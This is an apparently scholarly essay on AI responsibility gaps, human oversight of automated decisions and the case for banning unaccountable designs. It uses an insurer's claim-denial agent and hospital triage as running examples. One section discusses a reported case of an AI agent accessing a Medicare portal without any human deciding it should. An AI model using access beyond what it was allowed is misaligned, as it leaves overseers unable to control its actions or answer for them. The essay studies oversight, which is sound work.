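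Champagne answers that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This reply depends too much on the word "gap". Königs could drop it, say that sometimes nobody is responsible, and ask again why that is bad. Champagne also has in mind robots whose decisions have no causal link to their makers. If a manufacturer had some input into what a robot did, he says, the robot was not truly autonomous. The insurer's agent is nothing like that, since people chose its task, its workload and what happens to its drafts. For ordinary office software, Königs has the stronger argument, at least about blame. But Champagne's argument about timing still holds. He says that pressure on the makers of autonomous machines has to come before release, because afterwards they can plead that they had no say in what the machine did.

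Some who deny the gap appeal instead to an accepted rate of error. Lang and colleagues compare a factory whose customer tolerates 2.5% defective widgets with a diagnostic system that is right 97.5% of the time. On this argument, if the standard is reasonable and the system meets it, nobody did wrong and there is no missing culprit. At the insurer, the same tolerance would allow 30 mistaken refusals a day. A patient among the 30 could learn that the process met its standard. That may even be a good defence against blame, but it would not tell her what was wrong with her claim. If she only wants the money, she may not care, just as the buyer of a faulty widget only wants one that works.

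Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), denying that technology creates such a gap at all. Oimann and Tollon trace his position to Peter Strawson. Philosophers had assumed that we may hold people responsible because they already are, thanks to capacities such as control. In 1962 Strawson suggested the reverse, that practices such as resentment and gratitude determine who is responsible. If so, new machines may disturb those practices, but the practices can adapt.

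The danger, as Oimann and Tollon note, is that responsibility then seems to depend on whom most people blame. Small children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Followers of Strawson usually reply that the blame must also be fitting. At the insurer, everyone might get used to blaming the doctor who signs, but whether blaming her is fitting still seems to depend on what she could have known and done in 18 seconds.

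### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, a condition he calls responsibility abundance. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. For a person to be answerable for a harm, it is enough that she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, meets this condition, and Kiener thinks the many people behind a self-driving lorry would too.

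Kiener builds his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow or, if that is impossible, make it up to them or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing is to acknowledge his part, explain what he did and assure the family that he took their rights seriously. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, he would disrespect them. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what we expect of such a driver.

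To apply this to AI, Kiener has to account for outcomes that many people contribute to. When two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is fully, though not solely, responsible for the death, because sharing responsibility doesn't reduce anyone's part in it. More often, many people each contribute a little. In one example, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, which would not have happened with only one of these factors. Kiener holds both people answerable. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong her obligation to answer is, or who should be asked first, but not whether she is answerable. He excludes only someone whose contribution was a backup that never came into play.

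When many people are responsible, we can't hold all of them answerable in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

If Kiener is right, the insurer has many people to question when a wrongful refusal injures a patient. The doctor, the managers, the engineers and the executives all contributed, and all had some duty to guard against it. This seriously challenges the case for a ban, partly because Kiener requires so little of them. He distinguishes answerability from explainability, so the lorry driver may have met his duty to answer once he says that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control.

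But Kiener defines answering as giving the reasons that one took to justify one's own conduct. A manager can say why he set the daily number, an engineer why she thought the tests were adequate, and the doctor that she signed because the next file was waiting. The patient could collect a dozen such answers, all honest, and still not know why her record failed to support the operation. The lorry driver's case is different because nobody judged that the child should be hit, so once the driver has explained his driving, there is nothing else to justify. An insurer's refusal is presented as a judgement about the patient's claim, and she wants the reasons for that judgement.

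Kiener's condition also requires a harm. A patient whose refusal happened to be correct may not have been harmed, so his argument, unlike the case for a ban, doesn't support giving her someone to question.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Kiener and another philosopher, David Enoch, have argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can reply that, given abundance, those who come forward are already answerable. By declaring themselves responsible, they permit others to hold them to it, so singling them out is no longer arbitrary or unjust. The insurer's medical director, for example, might announce that she will answer for every denial the agent drafts. She would then be a system owner, who answers for how the whole process performs and not for each decision in it.

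Lang and colleagues defend a version of this view for hospitals, using Shlomo Cohen's term "forced supererogation". A supererogatory act is a good act beyond what duty requires, and it is forced when the only alternative is wrong, even though nobody could be blamed for choosing that alternative. For example, a hospital would do wrong in this way if it walked away from the family after an opaque diagnostic system missed a tumour. Lang and colleagues would have everyone involved take on a share of the responsibility, so that no single person has to carry all of it. They leave open whether this solution would suit other fields.

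Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even if they are not to blame for the harm. He compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger might, they would have failed to understand something about being parents. Goetze calls such ties moral entanglement, and thinks professionals are entangled with the systems they make because of the special connection between their own agency and what the systems do. He prefers this account to a rule imposed by a professional body, which would not explain why these people in particular should take responsibility. Computing associations are also weak, since they can expel members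 but cannot stop them from working.

These proposals describe how decent people behave after something goes wrong, but they help less with people who would rather not come forward. A company that gains from confusion about who is responsible has little reason to end it, and if the law obliges it to name someone, responsibility is no longer taken voluntarily. Opponents of a ban could accept that and propose requiring companies to name someone instead of prohibiting the designs.

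What such a person can do after a mistake depends on the mistake. The parents can deal with spilt gravy completely. The medical director can apologise, pay and have another doctor read the file. If the operation could wait, that may be enough, as a prompt appeal may be. If it could not, she can express regret and explain how the insurer came to rely on the agent. She can't supply the reasons somebody should have had before the refusal went out, and her declaration doesn't give her the 120 hours a day she would need to form them.

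### The puzzle in "foreseeably"

Under the proposed ban, the law would forbid designs that foreseeably leave no one accountable. The word "foreseeably" seems to give opponents a quick way to defeat it:

1. The ban applies to a design only if someone could have foreseen the loss of accountability.
2. So whoever adopted the design knew of that loss, or should have known.
3. That person could have chosen a different design.
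4. Knowledge and control are the two conditions of responsibility, so that person is responsible.
5. So the design leaves someone responsible after all, and the ban applies to nothing.

Most of this is correct, but the last step is mistaken. The insurer's managers had the figures and could have hired more doctors or accepted a slower process, so they are responsible for the process they chose. But a design is unaccountable if no human can answer for a consequential decision made under it, such as the refusal of one patient's operation. The managers never saw her file and may not know that she exists. Being responsible for choosing the design does not enable them to answer for that refusal.

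Supporters of a ban need the first four steps. It would be unfair to punish an organisation for a result that nobody could have foreseen or avoided, so the law can penalise the adoption of a design only if someone is responsible for adopting it. The same is true of most prohibitions, and nobody concludes that they are therefore empty.

A better argument for opponents is that the managers could answer for the particular refusal indirectly, by saying that it came from a process they had good reason to trust. The radiologist who deferred to a more accurate system gave the family the same kind of reason, and supporters of a ban were prepared to accept it. Opponents can ask why supporters should accept it from him but not from the managers.

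One difference is that the radiologist had looked at the image and knew what he was setting aside when he deferred. The managers' reason applies to every patient in the same way, so she can't contest it by pointing to something in her own record. It also depends on evidence that the agent is accurate, which will be hard to keep up to date if nobody checks its refusals. Still, these are differences of degree. If the insurer tested a sample of refusals every week and published the results, the managers' reason would become respectable. Supporters would then have to explain what she is still owed and why it matters enough to forbid the design. This is easiest where cases differ in ways that only someone who reads the file would notice.

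Step 3 also assumes that somebody chose the design, but it may have developed gradually. The insurer's doctor might have begun with 60 files a day, which she could read properly, and the number might have risen by 20% every quarter, passing 1,200 in a little over four years. Several managers might have come and gone in that time, each approving one modest increase, and none of them would have chosen to give her twenty times the work she could do. But each could have foreseen trouble, because even the first increase, to 72 files, would have required more than seven hours of review a day from a doctor who had six. This case is more accurately described as Kiener's abundance of responsibility than as a gap, because many people each contributed a little and it would be arbitrary to pick one of them.

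Opponents of a ban need to show that someone can identify the people who chose a design and make them answer for it soon enough to be useful. Robodebt suggests this is difficult, since it took years and more than one inquiry to establish what individual officials had done. Opponents must also show that people affected by a decision get what they are owed when someone answers only for the process. Supporters have yet to show that a ban would work better than pursuing those who choose such designs and offering a prompt review to anyone who asks.

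### What liability can buy

A legal version of the view avoids most of this philosophy, because the law can make someone pay without settling who was to blame. Under strict liability, a person must pay for the harm an activity or product causes even if nobody was at fault. Goetze mentions the rule that a farmer pays when his cows wander into a neighbour's field, which some writers have taken as a model for autonomous machines. Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the typical accidents of an activity it profits from, much as employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work.

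The European Union's revised strict liability rules, in Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products, treat software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

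That presumption is a sensible way to help people who can't see inside a machine. It also allows a court to award damages even when nobody has explained what happened, so a claimant may win because no explanation was available.

The directive would do little for the insurer's patient. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid hospital bill. If her health worsened because she went without the operation, she might have a claim against the maker of the agent. An insurer that only used someone else's agent would generally not be liable under the directive, though she could still sue the insurer under her policy.

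California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create strict liability. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. For example, a developer can still blame the insurer for giving the agent too much to do. AB 316 puts into law Himmelreich and Königs's philosophical argument that a machine's autonomy does not excuse the people who set it to work.

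Payment can cover an operation or replace lost wages, and the victim need not work out which of many contributors was at fault. Having to pay may also lead a company to change the design, depending on the sums involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that one denial in a hundred is wrong, that each wrongful denial costs the insurer $5,000 if the patient sues, and that 19 more doctors would cost $11,400 a day and catch every error. If all twelve patients wrongly denied each day sued, the insurer would owe $60,000 a day and would hire the doctors. If only one in ten sued, it would owe $6,000 a day on average and would save money by paying. Lawmakers could correct this by doubling the award, which would raise the average to $12,000 a day and make hiring the doctors less expensive again.

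If the agent improved until only one denial in a thousand was wrong, the insurer would owe about $6,000 a day at the original award, even if every wronged patient sued. It would therefore not hire the doctors, and nearly all the files would go unread. Anyone who cares only about the harm should be content, because there would be much less of it. But someone who accepts the first premise will object that as many patients as before would have no one who can answer for the decision. Liability gives an organisation no reason to explain its decisions to people who have suffered no loss that a court would recognise.

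Goetze objects that strict liability solves the wrong problem, because it deliberately avoids judging blame and leaves it unclear how anyone should regard the person who pays. This objection is unfair to strict liability as a policy, and he accepts that the policy may well be desirable. When an insurer refuses to pay a patient's bill, money solves the problem of the unpaid bill even if nobody ever tells her why the insurer refused.

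### Who the contracts make responsible

Organisations allocate responsibility by contract rather than waiting for courts to do so. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares what 14 policy documents governing nine AI coding tools say about ownership, liability, data and delegated use. All the providers let users keep the code that the system writes, but make them responsible for ensuring that it is correct and lawful.

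OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that its Copilot assistant's suggestions break no law and infringe no one's rights. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers use its services at their own risk, and the company's total liability is capped at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid. Replit and Cursor require users to cover the company's losses from certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but they lose it if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

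Anthropic's terms also cover "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. An agent that acts on its own for an hour therefore falls under much the same rules as a program that suggests a line of code. Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however independently it acted. This is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, but less so when an agent makes a long series of changes with little supervision.

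On paper, someone is always responsible, usually the customer. But a contract can assign the duty to check without providing the time to do it, and a user who runs more agents than she can follow is in much the same position as the insurer's doctor. She may not even know of the duty, since Treude found that the products rarely display these obligations and that developers may see them only when they open an account. The sample is limited to coding tools, partly under consumer terms, and a large insurer could probably negotiate something better. Such terms also do not bind people who never agreed to them, so a patient is not bound by what the insurer and its supplier settle between themselves about who bears a loss.

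### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In October 2026 OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary hearing about an agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A parliament is one of the forums Bovens had in mind, and a contract between a provider and its users does not limit what a parliament may ask. The case is a useful test of whether a company can answer for something no employee was following at the time.

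Representatives of a company in that position can tell a committee who decided to run the agent, what task and permissions it had, how staff were supposed to monitor it, when they noticed the access and what they have changed since. These are all questions about what people did, so people can answer with their own reasons. The committee can judge those reasons and press for consequences. Himmelreich would hold responsible those who controlled the risk, and Kiener would add anyone else who contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against. Both would expect the committee to have someone to question at the hearing.

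If no human decided to open the portal, however, nobody could give a human reason for opening it. Engineers might work out from the logs what led the agent to open it, but by Kiener's own definition that would be a causal explanation, like an eyewitness's detached report, and not an answer. This may not matter much if the agent only gained access to records. People whose records were within reach would want to know whether the agent saw them and whether it could happen again, and competent engineers with good logs could tell them. The company's account of its own conduct might then be all that anyone could reasonably ask for.

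It would be different if an agent had used such a portal to reject a patient's claim for a rebate. The company could produce the same witnesses and logs, and answer just as fully for deploying the agent. But the patient would want to know why she was not entitled to the money, and no one at the hearing would have considered that question.

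## The view that a ban would do more harm than good

Opponents of a ban can accept that nobody could tell such a patient why she was refused. Some of them think a process without an accountable human is occasionally worth having, because it leads to fewer fatal mistakes or spares people a dreadful choice. Others want more accountability and fear that a ban would encourage organisations to hire people to take the blame.

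### When the machine is safer

Lawmakers tend to insist most firmly on human involvement when the stakes are highest. In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Lobel (2024) finds this ironic, because she thinks AI has already proved effective in high-stakes fields such as medicine and transport. Where AI outperforms humans, she would give people a right to demand it and organisations a duty to use it, and she would sometimes forbid humans to intervene.

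In 2023 and again in 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Lobel approves of the first veto, partly because a person who can override the truck might make the road more dangerous. She also points out that aviation rules already take control away from people in some risky conditions. For example, planes may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

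Her main complaint is that people dwell on AI's mistakes without asking how often humans make the same ones. She wants lawmakers to compare the two on performance, how many people each can serve, how easily outsiders can understand them and trace their failures, how fast they improve, and who pays when they go wrong. This demand is fair, and it applies to explanations as well as errors. A doctor who gives a reason for refusing a claim may be mistaken about why she refused it. But a regulator can question her about that reason and check it against the record, which is impossible if nobody had a reason.

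A ban would affect only some of Lobel's examples. She praises a bank's program that interprets commercial loan agreements in seconds, a task that takes lawyers 360,000 hours a year, but reading a contract is not usually a consequential decision about anyone. She also cites a proposal to automatically clear the criminal records of people who are already eligible, which requires little individual judgement. A self-driving truck can swerve and kill somebody, but this does not involve a judgement on that person's case, so the claim to an account is much weaker than it is for the insurer's patient. Supporters of a ban should write the distinction between judging a person's case and other tasks into the law, since a carelessly drafted ban could put tired drivers back at the wheel. Lobel's argument is a real challenge to a ban in diagnosis and public administration, where decisions do concern one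 person's case and a machine may well make them better.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) address how much better autonomous weapons must be, and for whom. They deny that these weapons create the responsibility gap that Sparrow feared. A warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill, and so is a commander who sends out robots that are not fully competent to choose targets. But Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have given its cost, its value and who is at risk. If rain expected once in 300 years brings down a properly built bridge, the deaths are nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that people needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller think a robot's killing of a civilian could be blameless in the same way.

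They don't set the tolerance level by adding up the lives saved. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would halve everyone's risk, and 20 would die. Another would almost remove the risk for 19 million people but multiply it by five for the remaining million, and 11 would die. The second policy saves more lives, but the million could fairly object that it makes others safer at their expense.

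Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", and they want governments to test and license robot weapons. They set two conditions. An army with robots must endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human army would, and the danger must be as low as is technically feasible. Soldiers may gain more safety than civilians, as long as civilians gain some.

Simpson and Müller also reply to the objection that it is disrespectful to have a machine kill someone. They say people will get used to it, as they got used to artillery. People may well get used to refusals from machines too, but getting used to them would not help a patient find out what was wrong with her claim.

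### Ten lives a year

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department receives 50,000 patients a year. Triage nurses spend five minutes with each patient, decide how urgently each one needs a doctor, and can explain their decisions to anyone who asks. Some of those decisions are wrong, and every year 40 patients die who would have lived if a doctor had seen them sooner. An AI system could set the order from patients' records and vital signs as soon as they arrive, with nobody reviewing it. Careful trials show that this would reduce those deaths from 40 to 30 a year. No person could say why a particular patient had to wait, so the design would be unaccountable. A ban without exceptions would therefore prohibit it, and ten more patients would die each year than if the hospital used the system.

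A supporter of the ban could accept the extra deaths. The system lowers the average patient's risk of death by only 1 in 5,000, and a person might reasonably give up that much safety to deal with someone who can explain the decision. Lobel mentions experiments in which patients would forgo better care to have a human decide. She considers this irrational, but for a difference of 1 in 5,000 it may just be a preference. However, the law would impose that preference on all 50,000 patients, and few people would think the explanations worth the ten deaths that would result each year.

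Before accepting the ten extra deaths a year, a supporter of the ban should ask whether the hospital could avoid them and still have an accountable nurse. The system could set the order at once, and a nurse could then spend five minutes with each patient it had told to wait, with the power to move that patient up. If deaths stayed at 30, accountability would not conflict with saving lives, and the ban would have pushed the hospital towards a better design. But deaths might rise, because nurses would sometimes overrule the system when it was right. If they rose to 33, accountability would mean three extra deaths a year instead of ten, and supporters would still have to say whether it justified them.

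At that point they should allow the kind of exception that the cancer clinic without experts would get, provided that the hospital can meet the same requirements. It should also have to show who gains, because ten is a net figure. Suppose that 5,000 of the patients speak little of the local language, and that four of the 40 who die under the nurses are among them. The system misreads their incomplete records:

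| | Nurses | AI system | AI system, with nurses for the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 45,000 other patients | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Deaths among 5,000 with incomplete records | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 22 |

Using the system for everyone resembles Lenman's second policy, since it triples the risk for one group while halving it for the others. It saves ten lives overall, but Simpson and Müller could not approve it on that ground. Once the hospital looks at the breakdown, it can do better by letting nurses see the 5,000 patients whom the system would endanger most, as they did before, while the system sorts the rest. Someone would then be accountable for those 5,000 patients' places in the queue.

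Now suppose the system is exactly as accurate as the nurses and only saves money. Triage takes the nurses five minutes a patient, or about 4,200 hours a year, which costs about $250,000 at $60 an hour. A supporter of the ban can reject this trade, because the patients would lose their explanation and gain nothing, while the hospital would keep the money.

Saving money can also save lives, because hospitals spend money on treatment. If $250,000 would pay for night-time specialists who prevented ten deaths a year, refusing the saving would lead to as many deaths as refusing the better system. Supporters of a ban can reply that the hospital should find the money elsewhere, and that an operator who merely promises to spend a saving well has not proved any benefit. A rich hospital has no good answer to this, but a poor one may have one if it shows that it cannot afford both triage nurses and specialists,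 and commits the saving to the specialists.

Boards that approve biomedical research already face the question of cost. In *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) write that one leading American centre told them its board for studies on human participants cost about $4.5 million to run in 2024. AI might reduce such costs, but they insist that humans must always make the final decision, because ethical review involves value judgements that people should not hand over.

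They also doubt that the tools are good enough. In a preliminary review they cite, only five of 42 AI applications built for this work could describe what such a board does, what research it reviews and the usual requirements for informed consent. Better software may remove that doubt. The point about value judgements would remain, but a committee could meet the requirement on paper by approving whatever the software recommended.

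### Choices people may be glad to give up

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) defends some responsibility gaps for the sake of the people who would otherwise have to decide. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and no decision can reconcile them, so any choice leaves something to regret. One of his examples is a doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. People facing such a choice can tell themselves it is not tragic, make it and live with the guilt and blame, or pass it to someone else.

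Passing a tragic choice to another person only moves the burden. Social media companies, for instance, employ moderators to look at traumatic material so that their users don't have to. As far as anyone can tell, present-day machines feel no distress, so Danaher thinks they could take over some tragic choices with less human suffering. This would relieve people only if they also stopped expecting a human to bear the responsibility.

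Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to reliable machines that take account of the moral conflict. He also wants people to ask openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. Companies might otherwise use his argument as cover for what Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call agency laundering. One of their examples is Facebook, which cited the complexity of its algorithms when critics objected to antisemitic advertisements on its platform. Danaher replies that delegation is not agency laundering when nobody ought to bear responsibility for the choice. Public insurance funds could compensate anyone who suffers serious and unexpected harm.

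Danaher's argument covers only a small part of triage. Emergency staff are mostly trying to find out who is sicker, and they can be right or wrong about it. In the rare case where two patients have equal claims, the hospital could draw lots. Danaher accepts that lotteries are sometimes best, but says that in other cases we want a machine to weigh reasons, for example when a government divides money among hospitals. Patients who lose out in those cases, however, can ask what the reasons were. If there are no reasons left to weigh, a lottery spares the doctor the choice just as well as a machine would, and anyone can check that it was fair.

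Danaher even suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable because nobody can see how it weighs competing considerations. That might comfort the doctor, but it would keep the older patient's family from learning whether he lost because of his age. A less troubling way for a hospital to relieve its doctors could be to have a committee publish the rule in advance.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that a responsibility gap can have some value even when the choice is not tragic. They imagine a government choosing whether officials or an AI system should decide applications for financial aid. The two are equally accurate, and either will wrongly refuse some people. If officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wronging those applicants, which is bad for the officials. They may face punishment and guilt, and their lives may go worse even if nobody finds out.

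Mainz and colleagues take this last claim from the philosopher Victor Tadros. To support it, they describe a parent whose daughter Anna has been badly hurt in a fight. Either Anna or the other person started it, and nobody will ever know which. The parent still has reason to hope that Anna did not start it. If the claim is right, replacing the officials with an AI system removes something bad from the world, which is a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

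One may object that automation also denies officials the good of deciding correctly. Mainz and colleagues reply with an example about job applications, in which each correct decision earns 10 points and each wrong one loses 10. Someone who judges two applications correctly scores 20, and so does someone who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. Most people would rather be the first person, so Mainz and colleagues conclude that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more than doing right.

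This example depends mostly on the prejudice. If the fourth decision were an honest misreading, it would be far less clear that the second person's life had gone worse, and she would have treated three people correctly instead of two. Sparing conscientious officials responsibility is therefore a weak reason to automate, and if officials are prejudiced, the applicants have a much stronger reason to want them replaced. Automating to spare officials also benefits the wrong people. A claimant might find it strange that the state, to protect its officials from responsibility for mistakes, adopted a system that can't explain her refusal.

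### Hiring someone to blame

The insurer's doctor gets none of the relief that Danaher hopes for, because her name is on every refusal. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish would call her a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the passengers. Elish, as Danaher summarises her, argues that people who use automated vehicles can similarly take the blame for a crash in place of those who own and control the technology, even though the users usually have no say in how the vehicle works.

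A ban could put more people in this position. Suppose parliament forbids unaccountable designs, and the insurer responds by hiring nine more doctors. Each of the ten now has 120 files a day and three minutes for each, half the time an informed review takes. The insurer tells the regulator that qualified doctors with full power to refuse now review every denial. When a patient dies after a wrongful denial, the regulator finds that a qualified doctor signed it after three minutes, and the insurer now has ten doctors who can be made scapegoats instead of one.

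Supporters can reply that this design would still break the law, because the ban they want requires a human to have the capacity to review as well as to be present, and three minutes is too little time for that. The ban could also penalise the organisation and protect reviewers who report that they have too little time.

Green (2021) gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people appear unable to provide the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms without correcting them. For example, a city might want to buy a program that predicts which parents will harm their children. Critics say that the program is inaccurate, but the city answers that a social worker will make every final decision, and buys the program unchanged. When a social worker wrongly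 removes a child, the supplier says that its program only gave advice, and the city blames the social worker.

In an opinion piece quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and a co-author say that even "meaningful" human involvement is not an antidote to AI harm. Green's reasons are clearer in a later comment, reported in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), on the people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection. He says that they have many cases and a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at judging whether to ban an account. Hiring more staff can solve the first problem but not the second, so a requirement that overseers be capable of judging cases well may sometimes demand an ability that people don't have.

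Lawmakers also rarely say what the human is for. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes many roles a person might have in an automated process, such as correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, bearing the blame, slowing the process down or keeping a job. A person well placed for one role may be useless in another. The insurer's doctor, for example, can take the blame but cannot correct many errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want regulators to look at people and machines as a combined system instead of adding a human wherever a machine seems weak.

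Supporters of the ban have a fairly clear answer to this question, because the ban requires a human reviewer so that someone answers for the decision. She must understand the file and be able to refuse, but she need not be more accurate than the machine. So evidence that reviewers catch few errors would not be enough to defeat the case for the ban. There would be a serious problem if the law presented the reviewer as protection against errors, since the public would then trust a bad system because of her. It would also be a problem if reviewers tended to adopt the machine's conclusion even when they had plenty of time, because their reasons would then not really be their own.

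A ban need not require a human to approve every decision, and opponents who assume it does overstate its cost. If 900 of the insurer's 1,200 daily denials follow from plain facts, such as a lapsed policy, and only 300 depend on a medical judgement, the insurer could issue the 900 automatically and have a system owner answer for whether the rule works. The other 300 would take 30 hours of review a day, which would require five doctors instead of 20. However, the insurer would have a strong incentive to classify medical judgements as plain facts.

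### Justifying automation first

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

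A public review would have exposed the central weakness of Robodebt if officials had been honest. The department would have had to explain how it would oversee nearly ten times as many cases as its staff could investigate by hand. Lawyers and welfare groups could have asked what would happen to people who failed to reply, and learned of the plan to average their income. But officials who kept that plan from cabinet might have kept it from the public too, so the review would need someone with the power to demand documents.

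The people who approve a system can also be badly informed without anyone lying to them. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the result. Important assumptions and doubts can disappear even though each step looks competent. Hill has not tested this theory, but it could easily happen at the hospital. Its directors might read that the triage system saves ten lives a year and never see the figures for the 5,000 patients it endangers. Hill's remedy is that whoever authorises a decision must be able to obtain, understand and challenge the grounds for it.

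Lobel would probably object that only the machine has to be justified. She criticises scholars who want AI systems to be unlawful by default, because such a rule ignores the harm that existing human processes do. Her objection is sound, but there is a simple remedy. The agency could be required to publish the error rates of its present staff beside those of the proposed system, so that a legislature could see the harm that refusing the system would do.

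A proposal like this would suit several opponents of a ban. Simpson and Müller want governments to test weapons before licensing them, and Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. It's harder to apply to private companies, which have no electorate. A regulator would have to review the insurer's plans instead, and it might see only what the insurer chose to send.

Green's alternative is in one sense also a prohibition, since an agency may not use an algorithm until the public has approved it. But after an honest debate, a legislature could decide that a system's benefits justify using it even though nobody can explain its individual decisions. The proposed ban would forbid that system unless it met the conditions for an exception.

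### Where the positions part

Hardly anyone in this debate defends the insurer's original design. The first disagreement is about whether it is enough for someone to be responsible for a design. People who trace responsibility to managers and engineers think it often is enough, and a legislature that approved an algorithm under Green's procedure could take the same view. Supporters of a ban think a person whose case required judgement may also ask for the reasons in that case. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement because it is a moral one.

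Supporters and opponents of a ban also disagree about how well people can review work at the volume machines produce, and evidence can help resolve this. Supporters assume that a reviewer with enough time can form her own judgement. Green doubts that people can provide the oversight that laws expect of them, and Lobel thinks that human involvement makes the result worse in some fields. If these doubts are right even about reviewers with ample time, a ban would force many organisations to either give up automation or break the law.

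Opponents also doubt that a ban could define unaccountable designs in general terms without forbidding useful systems or letting through any organisation that employs someone with the right job title. The definition would have to cover a workflow that gives ten doctors three minutes each, but not a self-driving truck or an automated notice that a policy has lapsed.

Finally, the two sides disagree about how organisations would respond to a ban. The insurer might hire enough doctors, stop using the agent for medical judgements, or look for the cheapest signature that would satisfy an inspector. If most organisations looked for the cheapest signature, the scapegoat objection would succeed, however strong the patient's claim to an account.

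## What people can understand and control when they supervise automated work

Even a reviewer with plenty of time lacks control if the software determines which options she has. Designers sometimes limit the options because a tired or distracted person may pick a dangerous one. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such limits affect the people who work under them.

### Taking options away

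They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of simulated flights by a delivery drone. After 30 seconds the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. When the video stopped, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left one group with all six to choose from and the other groups with four, two or one. On the tenth flight every action led to a crash, so everyone had experienced at least one crash before filling in a questionnaire.

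Over the first nine flights, participants with one option chose correctly more often and decided faster than the other groups. They also agreed less strongly with the statement that they were responsible for the crash. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or felt responsibility among the groups with two, four and six options.

People were more accurate only when the AI left them a single option. On those nine flights it never removed the right action, so they could hardly go wrong, and their higher accuracy doesn't show better judgement. Cutting the list from six actions to two removed four bad ones but made no measurable difference. If the AI had sometimes greyed out the right action, the group with one option would have made the same mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show how safe such a restriction is when the system makes mistakes, which is when an organisation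 wants a supervisor.

The questionnaire measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. No participant could have saved the drone on the tenth flight, so none met the control condition for that crash. Yet the people who had several options felt more responsible. They may have felt in control because the screen offered them a choice. They may also have been thinking of the earlier flights, on which they had crashed more drones. If the first explanation is right, an organisation could make its reviewers feel responsible by offering them choices that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Although the participants with one option felt less responsible themselves, the groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the system's developer.

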